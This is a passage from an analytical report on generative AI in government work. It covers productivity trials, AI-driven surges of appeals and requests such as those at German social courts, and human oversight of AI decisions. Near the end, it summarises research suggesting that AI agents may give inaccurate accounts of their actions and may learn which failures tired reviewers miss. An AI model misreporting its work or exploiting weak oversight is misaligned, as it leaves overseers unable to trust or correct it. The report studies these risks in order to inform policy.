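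Extra work elsewhere could also cancel out the gain that users report on their own tasks. A colleague who receives a hasty AI draft can spend more time on it than the sender saved, and the public can use AI to create more work for the agency. Uncaught errors may later lead to appeals.

### What has changed since 2024

AI models have improved greatly since these trials, so the results probably understate what current tools can do on a single task. The results are a better guide to what prevents faster tasks from producing more output, because better models do not by themselves remove constraints such as the planning office's shortage of lawyers.

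Evaluations tend to lag behind changes in the tools and the institutions that use them. The Department for Business and Trade tested its own chatbot, Redbox, from December 2024 to March 2025. *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), the evaluation, came out 18 months after the test ended. By then the department had renamed the tool, and the government had replaced the department with a new one.

The department's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) describes a move from a general chatbot to help with specific, repeatable jobs, such as checking the quality of advice to ministers and finding information about companies in internal databases. A specialised tool is easier to evaluate, because the department can count how many pieces of advice officials complete and how many come back for correction.

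Other British bodies are adopting tools for particular jobs. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* gives a transcription tool for probation officers as an example of an opportunity to raise productivity. Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026) reports that ministers promised a wider rollout at the Ministry of Justice would save "thousands of days" of staff time. This is a forecast, and the number of days saved would not show how many more court cases or probation meetings took place.

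Officials have adopted AI without waiting for trials. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 55 per cent of British public sector workers used generative AI in March 2025, up from 22 per cent in 2023, although only 36 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) cites a separate survey of 1,265 civil servants, of whom 30 per cent used AI at work. The 55 per cent figure may be higher partly because Esnaashari and colleagues included teachers and health workers and recruited through an online panel whose members may be keener on technology.

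Unofficial use makes it harder to measure how much time AI saves. According to Hill, 59 per cent of the civil servants who used AI relied at least sometimes on tools their department had not given them. In a trial that compares staff with and without a licence, both groups may therefore be using AI. The trial would then measure the benefit of the official tool over the unofficial ones, which could be small even if AI saves a lot of time.

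### A trial that could settle it

The Central Bank of Ireland ran a randomised trial of generative AI with 143 staff, about 7 per cent of its workforce, and published its analysis plan in advance. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) concludes that generative AI can significantly improve performance, but only under certain conditions. Staff worked on two set tasks, one on understanding documents and one on analysing data, so the trial could not test whether a whole office would get through more of its work.

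A trial of throughput would have to randomise offices rather than individual staff, because cases pass between colleagues. A benefits department could introduce a tool in a randomly chosen half of its local offices, and in the others a year later. It would count the claims each office decided per hour of staff time, including the hours of managers, lawyers and anyone else who checked the work. It would also record how many claims arrived, and compare each office with its own figures from the year before.

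Experienced officials could measure quality by deciding a random sample of claims again without knowing which offices had used AI. The department should track appeals long enough to see whether quick decisions led to more of them. It should also record unofficial use of AI in both groups.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose output varies between offices by about 10 per cent for reasons unrelated to AI. With 20 offices in each group, a difference of 6 per cent or more would appear by chance in about one trial in 17, so a real gain of the size Copilot might offer would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 offices in each group, a difference of more than 3 per cent would seldom appear by chance.

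With enough offices, the department could also test the claim that governments should simplify their procedures before adopting AI. A quarter of the offices would get the AI tool, a quarter would get a simpler procedure, a quarter would get both and the rest would change nothing. If the tool worked nearly as well under the old procedure as under the new one, agencies would have little reason to delay adopting it. If it raised output only in offices with the simpler procedure, the result would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main gains come after an organisation changes how it works.

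## Whether AI also increases the load

A benefits office that is only just keeping up will fall behind if AI helps it decide 6 per cent more claims but claims rise by 10 per cent. Claimants, companies and the office's own staff can use AI to produce text that somebody in the office has to read.

### How effort limits demand

Many public services receive fewer requests than people are entitled to make, partly because making a request takes time, money, skill and effort. To appeal against a benefit decision, for example, a claimant has to learn that she can, find the right form, write a convincing letter and send it before the deadline. These demands are called friction, and some people give up because of them. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes friction as a form of rationing that limits planning objections, letters to elected representatives, freedom-of-information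 requests and responses to consultations.

Governments sometimes depend on this rationing. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of entitled people who claimed in the past. If everyone entitled claimed, the budgets would be too small.

A simple model predicts that more people will apply when applying becomes easier, because people apply if they value the expected gain more than the time and effort it takes. Suppose a claimant has a one-in-five chance of winning €300, so her expected gain is €60. She won't appeal if it would take a weekend that she values at €100, but she will if a chatbot can write the appeal in ten minutes, even though her chance of winning is the same. Individuals rarely calculate like this, but Schmitz and colleagues say the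 model often describes a whole population well. Demand also rose when earlier technology made requests easier. After Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33 per cent.

AI can explain the rules, write the letter, and track deadlines and replies, which spares people some of the stress of dealing with officials. It also makes mass claims cheaper for companies that seek compensation on people's behalf in return for a share of the money.

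### Eighty-four possible surges

Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where people's use of AI causes a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, and the surge strains the service. They looked for examples in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including courts, benefits, health and tax. They used a language model with web search to propose 2,288 services to investigate, then used further model calls to gather evidence on most of these and review it sceptically. One researcher then checked each case before accepting or rejecting it.

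A case qualified only if there was a specific way AI could make the service easier to use, there was good evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty candidates qualified, leaving 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 58 of the 84, government officials themselves attributed the change to AI.

In 60 per cent of the cases, the service received more requests, and in 90 per cent the requests became more complex. Half showed both changes. In 87 per cent, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the procedure themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of widespread use of agents that navigate government websites on their own. Most users acted in good faith. Exceptions included Brazilians who claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates and American campaigns that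 challenged voters' registrations in bulk.

Schmitz and colleagues warn that their data do not show that AI caused these surges or how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the volume began to rise before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Their search could find only surges that somebody had already blamed on AI, so it probably missed many others. People can easily recognise a long AI-written letter but not a short form that an AI tool filled in, which may partly explain why complex requests are so common in the data.

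They also argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have misjudged the cause independently. But such mistakes need not be independent, because officials who have read about chatbots in the news may all attribute a rise in their own caseloads to chatbots.

### Germany's social courts

German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, are among the most serious cases in the data. Schmitz and colleagues cite a report that caseloads at some of these courts rose by 55 per cent in 2025, largely because of AI. The courts' own figures suggest that only urgent applications, in which claimants ask for a quick provisional ruling, rose this steeply.

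At Duisburg, urgent applications rose by 53.2 per cent, from 705 to 1,080, but new cases as a whole rose by only 13.4 per cent (Sozialgericht Duisburg, *Pressebericht 2025*, 2026). Total caseloads elsewhere grew at similar rates, by 8.2 per cent in Saxony (Medienservice Sachsen), about 16 per cent at Berlin's court (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg, 2026) and almost 20 per cent in Hesse (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026).

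The Duisburg court thinks AI was a major cause of the rise in urgent applications, which began in the second half of the year. Many applicants had no lawyer and used chatbots to overcome language barriers or the shortage of specialist lawyers. Their submissions were often extremely long, and judges regularly found invented laws and court rulings in them. Some submissions in the German case ran to more than 4,000 pages, according to Schmitz and colleagues.

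But the court received more new cases in every year from 2016 to 2021, before chatbots existed, than in 2025. Urgent applications about the basic benefit for job seekers fell from 1,273 in 2016 to 728 in 2025. New lawsuits in the surrounding state's social courts also fell, from 89,384 in 2018 to 66,308 in 2025, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

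Duisburg's judges finished 8 per cent fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, but the court also had 6 per cent less judicial staff time. Cases finished per full-time judge fell by only 2 per cent, which is weak evidence that long AI-written submissions slowed the judges down. The backlog grew by 4.4 per cent. Lawsuits that ended in 2025 had taken 13.65 months on average, down from 14.8, but this average excludes cases still waiting, so delays from the new surge may not appear in it for another year or two.

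It is also uncertain how much of the rise AI caused. The Hessian courts point to a weak economy and rising living costs. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) notes that people seldom label AI-written submissions, so judges can only estimate how many there are. According to a Bundestag document, the federal government told members of parliament that it had no concrete findings of a recent increase in AI-written submissions in other branches of the courts.

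The surge continued between January and July 2026, when urgent cases against job centres, which pay the basic benefit, rose by 125 per cent from the same months of 2025, while ordinary lawsuits rose by 19 per cent. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) discusses these figures, which come from three campaign groups. One of the groups says job centres now make much harsher decisions. In August the president of the Federal Social Court warned that AI-written applications could block the courts (Rath, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

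Both explanations may be right, since a harsh decision gives people a reason to go to court and a chatbot makes it easier. Either could also explain why urgent applications grew so much faster than lawsuits, because chatbots may recommend them too readily, but a job centre that stops somebody's rent payments also creates a real emergency.

### Longer cases and longer letters

American federal courts are a better place to study AI's effect because most filings there are public. Shah and Levy (2026), cited by Schmitz and colleagues, found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share of cases that people bring without a lawyer, and in the average length of those cases. This is stronger evidence than judges' impressions because it comes from court records that cover the years before and after ChatGPT's release. Still, the link to AI is an inference. More people could also represent themselves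 if there were fewer affordable lawyers, although that would not obviously make their cases longer.

In Britain, most of the evidence is testimony from officials. Newport City Council in Wales reported a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing" (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* describes schools receiving long complaints that confidently misstate the law, which senior teachers have to answer.

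The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's freedom-of-information law, has said that AI "may explain" why many public bodies received more requests in 2025, according to The MJ. It has also noticed more requests and follow-up correspondence that appear to be AI-written. Public bodies have told the ICO about requests that misquote legislation or need a lot of clarification, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*. A resident who once wrote one line asking for the leisure centre's contract might now send three pages that cite five laws. An official would then have to work out what she wants, check the laws and explain why some do not apply.

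### Work that organisations make for themselves

Officials can overload their own colleagues in the same way. Suppose AI saves an official 30 minutes on a briefing, but the briefing grows from four pages to seven. If a page takes three minutes to read, each reader loses nine minutes. With three readers, the organisation still saves three minutes overall. With twelve, it loses 78 minutes, even though the official would accurately report in a survey that AI saved her 30 minutes.

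Poor drafts can also cancel out the time saved. If one AI-written draft in four contains mistakes that take a colleague two hours to repair, repairs take an average of 30 minutes per draft, as much time as the writer saved. Recipients of such "workslop" told researchers that they thought less of its senders, but an organisation also needs to know how long the repairs took.

None of the big Copilot trials had a good measure of the time colleagues spend reading or correcting AI output. The Department for Business and Trade deducted only the time that users themselves wasted on it. The true time saving could therefore be much smaller than the trials' estimates. It could also be larger, if AI makes some documents clearer or shorter.

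Limiting the length of briefings would be simpler than having readers use AI to condense the longer documents. If one official uses AI to expand three points into two pages and another uses it to reduce them to three points again, they gain nothing, and the software could introduce a mistake at either step.

### When a backlog starts to grow

A small rise in demand can cause long delays if an office is already close to its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a case spends in an office, in days, is

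1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day).

An office that can handle 110 cases a day and receives 100 takes an average of 1/(110 − 100) = 0.1 day per case. If arrivals rise to 109 a day, the average becomes a full day. If they rise above 110, the backlog keeps growing and the average never stabilizes.

Suppose arrivals rise by 55 per cent to 155 a day, and staff spend 100 minutes on a case, 40 of them reading. A tool that makes reading five times as fast cuts the reading to 8 minutes and the case to 68. This raises capacity about 1.47-fold to 162 cases a day, just enough to keep up. But if submissions also double in length, reading takes 16 minutes with the tool and a case takes 76. Capacity is then only about 145 cases a day, and the backlog grows by about 10 a day.

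| Arrivals per day | Length of submissions | AI reading tool | Capacity per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Usual | No | 110 | 0.1 day per case |
| 100 | Double | No | 79 | Backlog grows by 21 a day |
| 155 | Usual | No | 110 | Backlog grows by 45 a day |
| 155 | Usual | Yes | 162 | About 0.15 day per case |
| 155 | Double | No | 79 | Backlog grows by 76 a day |
| 155 | Double | Yes | 145 | Backlog grows by 10 a day |

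Longer submissions can overwhelm an office even if their number doesn't rise. This matters because Schmitz and colleagues describe more cases of added complexity than of added volume.

The times in the table assume that cases arrive at random, that the work each one needs varies at random (exponentially), and that the office handles them in order, like one very fast worker. In a real office, each case would take at least 100 minutes, so 0.1 day is too low. The estimate of backlog growth needs fewer assumptions because it depends only on averages, but it still assumes that staff read everything, that the tool works as fast on long texts as on short ones, that nobody spends time checking its output, and that delays do not change how many people apply. If staff spent 10 minutes per case checking the tool's work, capacity would be about 141 cases a day even with submissions of the usual length,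 and the backlog would grow by 14 a day.

A rise of 55 per cent in all cases is also far more than Duisburg experienced. With Duisburg's rise of 13.4 per cent, the office would receive about 113 cases a day, and the reading tool would be more than enough even if the cases doubled in length. A general assistant that raised output by 6 per cent, the upper limit implied by the British Copilot trial, would raise capacity to 117 cases a day. The office would then keep up only if submissions stayed about as long as before.

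### Demand that people are entitled to make

More appeals are not necessarily a problem to suppress. According to figures that Sell discusses, Germans lodged about half a million objections against job centres in 2025. Between a quarter and a third of the objections that job centres resolved led to at least a partial correction, and about half of those corrections were due to the office's errors or omissions. If those shares hold for all the objections, job centres' own mistakes account for roughly 64,000 to 85,000 successful objections a year. People who gave up because objecting was too difficult would have had to live with similar mistakes.

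Many of these people also cannot find a lawyer. According to a preamble to the Bundestag document, there are 1,619 specialists in German social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law. A chatbot may invent a court ruling, but some claimants would not appeal without its help. Local Government Lawyer notes that people who used to struggle with formal letters can also use AI to complain or ask for information.

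Success rates could show whether the additional cases have merit, but the available figures are hard to interpret. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2 per cent of the lawsuits that courts decided in 2025, down from 23.4 per cent in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The rate would have fallen about this much if every additional case had failed. But many of the cases decided in 2025 must have begun before the surge, and the rate had moved by nearly two percentage points between 2021 and 2022. The rate also leaves out 1,403 cases in which the authority conceded before a ruling.

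Schmitz and colleagues think operational collapse is unlikely. They describe the strain so far as moderate and less severe than earlier surges such as mass comment campaigns. They expect governments to control future surges, if necessary by restoring friction. This is more reassuring for agencies than for the public, since an agency can clear its backlog by making it harder for people to apply.

### Fees, limits and forms

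Governments explicitly responded to flooding in 56 per cent of the 84 cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small changes to the service's design in 13. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether these responses worked. The table below builds on their comparison of the options.

| Response | Speed | Likely effect | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast if the law allows them and a payment system exists | Fewer requests, but not shorter ones | People with little money |
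| Limits per person | Fast if the agency can tell users apart | Fewer requests from heavy users | People with several genuine problems |
| In-person appointments | Fast, but staff must run them | Fewer requests | People who are ill, live far away or cannot leave work |
| Identity checks | Fast where digital identity exists, otherwise slow | Fewer fake and duplicate requests | People without the right documents |
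| Structured forms | Often slow, because systems and laws must change | Shorter requests that staff can process faster | People whose problem does not fit the form |
| AI triage | Fairly fast for a tool that does one step | Less time spent sorting | People whose requests the software ranks too low |

A fee deters people with little to gain, including some with strong cases. Suppose one claimant has a 60 per cent chance of winning €50 and another has a 5 per cent chance of winning €5,000. Their expected gains are €30 and €250. A €40 fee would deter the first claimant, who will probably win, but not the second, who will probably lose. Refunding the fee to winners would make an appeal worthwhile for the first claimant, as long as she could spare €40 until it was decided.

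The German states of Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee in November 2026, and a welfare association objected, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026). Schebitz (2026) reports in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* that the state justice ministers then agreed to examine whether claimants should contribute to the cost of AI-written urgent applications. If the charge applied only to AI-written applications, courts would need to identify them, and claimants could avoid it by hiding their use of AI. A charge on every urgent application would avoid this problem, but people who wrote their own would also have to pay.

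NRV (2026), a statement from a German judges' association, instead suggests a simple online procedure that helps people apply. Claimants could state which benefit has stopped, when their money will run out and which decision they dispute. A judge would then have the important facts without searching through forty pages. Such a form would shorten submissions but could also increase their number, because it would be easier for claimants and AI agents to complete.

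A government can sometimes target whoever profits from mass claims. In the Netherlands, companies collected fees for objecting to property tax valuations on householders' behalf. A narrow legal reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain kinds of request, but householders could still object.

The ICO has relied on guidance. Its *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* offers public bodies website text that asks people to check that any AI-written request reflects what they want to know. This stops nobody from making a request, but it works only if people read the text and follow it.

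mySociety recommends looking for ways to serve many people at once. If 300 residents ask a council why it closed a swimming pool, the council could publish the documents and refer all 300 to them. This works for public information but not for benefit appeals, where each claimant's circumstances differ.

### Who gets read first

AI triage software ranks incoming submissions so that officials can read the most important or urgent ones first. This can raise an agency's capacity without charging anyone, but it also influences whose arguments officials hear.

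Suppose an office receives 1,000 objections a week and can read only 700 carefully, and 100 of the objections reveal a serious mistake by the office. If staff chose 700 at random, they would miss about 30 of these. If software put 95 of them in the pile for careful reading, staff would miss only five. But random selection would spread the missed cases across all kinds of claimant, whereas the software might repeatedly miss the same kind, such as people who write short letters in poor German.

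This could happen if the software learned from past cases in which well-written letters tended to succeed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that good writing is no longer a reliable sign of effort or knowledge. Such software would therefore favour people with the best AI tools and penalise those who write without help. But software could also be better than a tired official at finding a valid point in a badly written letter. An agency could check by having staff read a random sample of low-ranked letters and comparing the software's mistakes across different groups of claimants.

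Ranking submissions by facts, such as whether a family is about to lose its home, would make style less important. But once claimants know which facts get priority, more of them will claim those facts, and chatbots can advise them to. German social courts already treat cases faster when claimants show that they are urgent. This faster treatment may have contributed to the surge in urgent applications, although harsher decisions could also have caused it.

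Agencies and the people who write to them could also end up in an arms race. According to Bayerische Staatszeitung, a group of conservative lawyers in Bavaria wants courts to have effective AI assistants and protection against abusive submissions, so that courts are not at a disadvantage to law firms and companies. If companies responded by writing even more, the courts' new capacity would bring little relief. A limit on length would help more, as long as judges could make exceptions for complicated cases.

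### Measuring the net effect

To find out whether AI leaves an agency better or worse off, researchers need to know how many minutes of staff work arrive each day as well as how many requests. In the queue example, the office starts with 100 cases a day that take 100 minutes each, or 10,000 minutes of work, and has enough staff for 11,000. If 155 cases of the usual length arrive and the tool cuts each to 68 minutes, the work takes 10,540 minutes a day and the office keeps up. If those 155 cases are twice as long and each takes 76 minutes with the tool, the work rises to 11,780 minutes and the office falls behind.

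Agencies could calculate this from records of how many submissions they receive, how long the submissions are and how long staff spend on each, including the time colleagues spend checking or repairing AI output. The records should start before ChatGPT's release, because in a series that begins in 2024 a return to normal could look like a new surge, as Duisburg's figures show.

Researchers could isolate AI's share of the change by comparing a service that accepts letters of any length with a similar one that uses short forms, before and after chatbots spread. If AI-written text is the main cause, work should grow faster at the service that accepts letters. A recession or a harsher benefits policy should affect both services more equally.

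Agencies could also ask a random sample of applicants whether they used AI, with a promise that the answer will not affect their case. Linking the answers to case outcomes would show whether people who use AI succeed as often as similar people who do not. If they do, much of the additional work consists of claims that people used to be deterred from making by the difficulty of making them, and an agency that suppressed those claims would leave its own mistakes uncorrected. AI companies also hold useful data. Schmitz and colleagues cite research by Iscenko and others (2026) that classified about 1 per cent of requests to Google's Gemini as seeking help in dealing with government.

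## Whether officials can still catch the machine's mistakes

An office that uses AI to keep up with its claims still needs someone to notice when the AI is wrong. With decision support, that person is the official who signs the decision. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how well people catch AI errors, and the results vary a good deal with who is checking and the kind of error.

### Two ways to miss a mistake

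An official makes an error of commission when she follows bad advice from the software, for example by refusing a claim after it counted a payslip twice and recommended refusal. She makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem that the software also failed to flag, such as a forged medical certificate.

Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards. A claimant may appeal against a wrongful refusal, but nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received or an inspection that never happened.

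Limited attention is the root cause of both errors, according to work by Parasuraman and Manzey discussed in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*. To check a recommendation properly, an official has to redo much of the work. The more files she has waiting, the more reason she has to trust the software without checking.

Reliable software makes both errors more likely, because people stop looking for mistakes they seldom find. An official who reviews 100 recommendations a day should come across five mistakes a day if 5 per cent are wrong, but only one every two weeks if 0.1 per cent are wrong. At the lower rate, she will find nothing on most days, however carefully she checks. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image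 in a hundred did.

Poorer checking does not necessarily mean more mistakes overall. If nobody checked the tool with the 0.1 per cent error rate, it would get 1,000 decisions in a million wrong. Reviewers of the other tool would have to catch 98 per cent of its mistakes to do as well. The danger is greatest where a tool is reliable on most cases and poor on a few, because officials learn to trust it on the cases it handles well and then trust it on the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI performance as "jagged", because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simple. An official who has seen a model make sense of a complicated work history may not think to check its addition.

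### What experiments have found

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions like those public bodies make. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Special deference to machines would have led participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but they did not do so in the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904).

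The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It could be hard to spot in an office because an official who overrules the software for only some claimants appears to be paying attention.

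The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it also found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They compared trust in machines with trust in experts, so their results cannot show that people check either well.

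In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) directly tested how people check AI output. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to compare greenhouse gas figures with tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand to control the mistakes.

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of mistakes that workers caught |
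|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, but wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions | 31% |

In another table the figure was right, but workers could tell only if they knew that there are two methods of reporting emissions from electricity, and only 21 per cent gave the right answer. People who did not know the rules accepted wrong figures and rejected right ones, which suggests that ignorance was as much to blame as trust. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how many errors the suggestions caused. A benefits office should expect a similar pattern. Almost anyone would query a claimant's age entered as 412, but only somebody who knows the earnings rules would notice that the software had applied last year's threshold.

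Some of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more mistakes through but rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers with a low opinion of AI caught more mistakes than those who liked it. In the part of the task that counted, four of the seven figures were wrong. Real tools err far less often, so officials using them might catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

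Professionals follow bad advice too. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers put mistakes into the advice on three cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second, although all the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output. Part of the gap reflects help that the second group did not get, because the first group had good advice rather than none.

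*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares the accuracy of 259 clinicians with and without AI. They were right in 66 per cent of hospital cases without AI and in 56 per cent when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. With selective prediction, in which the system withholds predictions that are likely to be unreliable and tells users it has done so, accuracy recovered to 64 per cent. But the clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments than they had without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an error of omission.

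More research by the reviewer does not always help either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked non-experts to check answers from GPT-4 after telling them that the model was usually but not always right. After researching the answers online, people became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

Several studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found it with four that did not. All four of the latter used experts working on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts on realistic tasks did show automation bias, the evidence was much weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports rates below 10 per cent among both cadets at the US military academy at West Point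 and the general public, though it tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials about algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the tool's advice with their own judgement. Some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it.

Interviews cannot reveal mistakes that the officials never noticed. Still, the pattern is encouraging for agencies whose reviewers know the work, and it is consistent with Beck and colleagues' finding about rules. According to the survey, weak incentives caused much of the bias in earlier studies. The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered did not help, but it was only 75 pence, and a caseworker who cares about her claimants has a better reason to check. The trial in Pakistan suggests that expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it.

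### Two documents that nobody checked

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations. After the department published the report in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a revised version, which drops the false references and discloses that Deloitte used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

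A similar mistake contributed to a decision in England. In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on advice from West Midlands Police. The force's evidence cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the committee, saying that the nonexistent match had come from Microsoft Copilot. The home secretary told Parliament that she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

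The chief inspector of constabulary found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured, and that its case contained inaccuracies besides the one Copilot supplied. The force's preference for a ban probably helped Copilot's error go unnoticed, much as stereotypes made bad advice more persuasive in the Dutch experiment.

Checking a library catalogue would have exposed the false references, and checking a fixture list would have exposed the false match. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught most simple mistakes like these because checking was their whole task. People who read a long report for its conclusions have no particular reason to look up a footnote. Outsiders found both errors because the documents were public and controversial. Usually only one person outside the office reads an ordinary benefit refusal, and that person may not know the rules well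 enough to see that it is wrong.

### Losing the skill to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", drawing on the control rooms of industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching gives the operator little practice at running the process, and the failure is likely to involve an unusual situation, since the machine can deal with the usual ones. Bainbridge also noted that even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

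A benefits office that automates routine claims would face the same problem, because its officials would see only the difficult ones.

Some of the best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it to help spot growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. The doctors were experienced, and beginners who have never worked unaided may have less skill to fall back on.

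*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An official using an ordinary tool has one recommendation to judge for each claim. An agent handling the same claim might search three registers, change its plan, write to an employer and draft a decision, asking for approval several times. Its log grows faster than the official can read it, and its account of its actions may be inaccurate. After many harmless requests, she starts to approve them without thinking, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent to follow its stated plan and assumed that code was correct because it had passed automatic tests.

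They also fear that poor checking could make later models harder to check. Just as training on people's ratings can teach a model to flatter, training on tired reviewers' approvals could favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries. A model might also learn which failures reviewers tend to miss.

The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence that overseeing agents wears people down is programmers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search result. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. The reply applies most strongly to the kind of government that Ilves and colleagues propose, in which officials supervise agents and handle the exceptions,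 because those officials would get the least practice at the work that requires the most skill.

### Rules that require a person

Governments often respond to such worries by requiring human oversight. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking required. He also concluded that the policies therefore legitimise tools without making them safe, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If that decision goes wrong, the official may also take the blame in place of the managers who bought the tool and the company that sold it.

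Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all for the decision in question, and produce evidence that people can oversee the tool in the way the agency proposes. The public and its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

The harm an oversight rule does depends on what the agency would do without one. If the agency would otherwise abandon a bad tool, the rule gives it an excuse to go ahead, but if it would otherwise run the tool with no supervision, even a distracted reviewer will stop some mistakes. Green's proposal deals with both possibilities, but it requires collecting evidence, and an overloaded agency may have little time for that.

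The European Union's AI Act contains the most prominent oversight rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies somebody from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

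Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. Awareness is a weak safeguard. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI critically, but bad advice still hurt their performance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on suppliers and neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it does not decide how long a caseworker has for each file. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify how much time those people must have.

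None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that these include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They also include public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A benefits agency that installs a system in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

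### A million decisions

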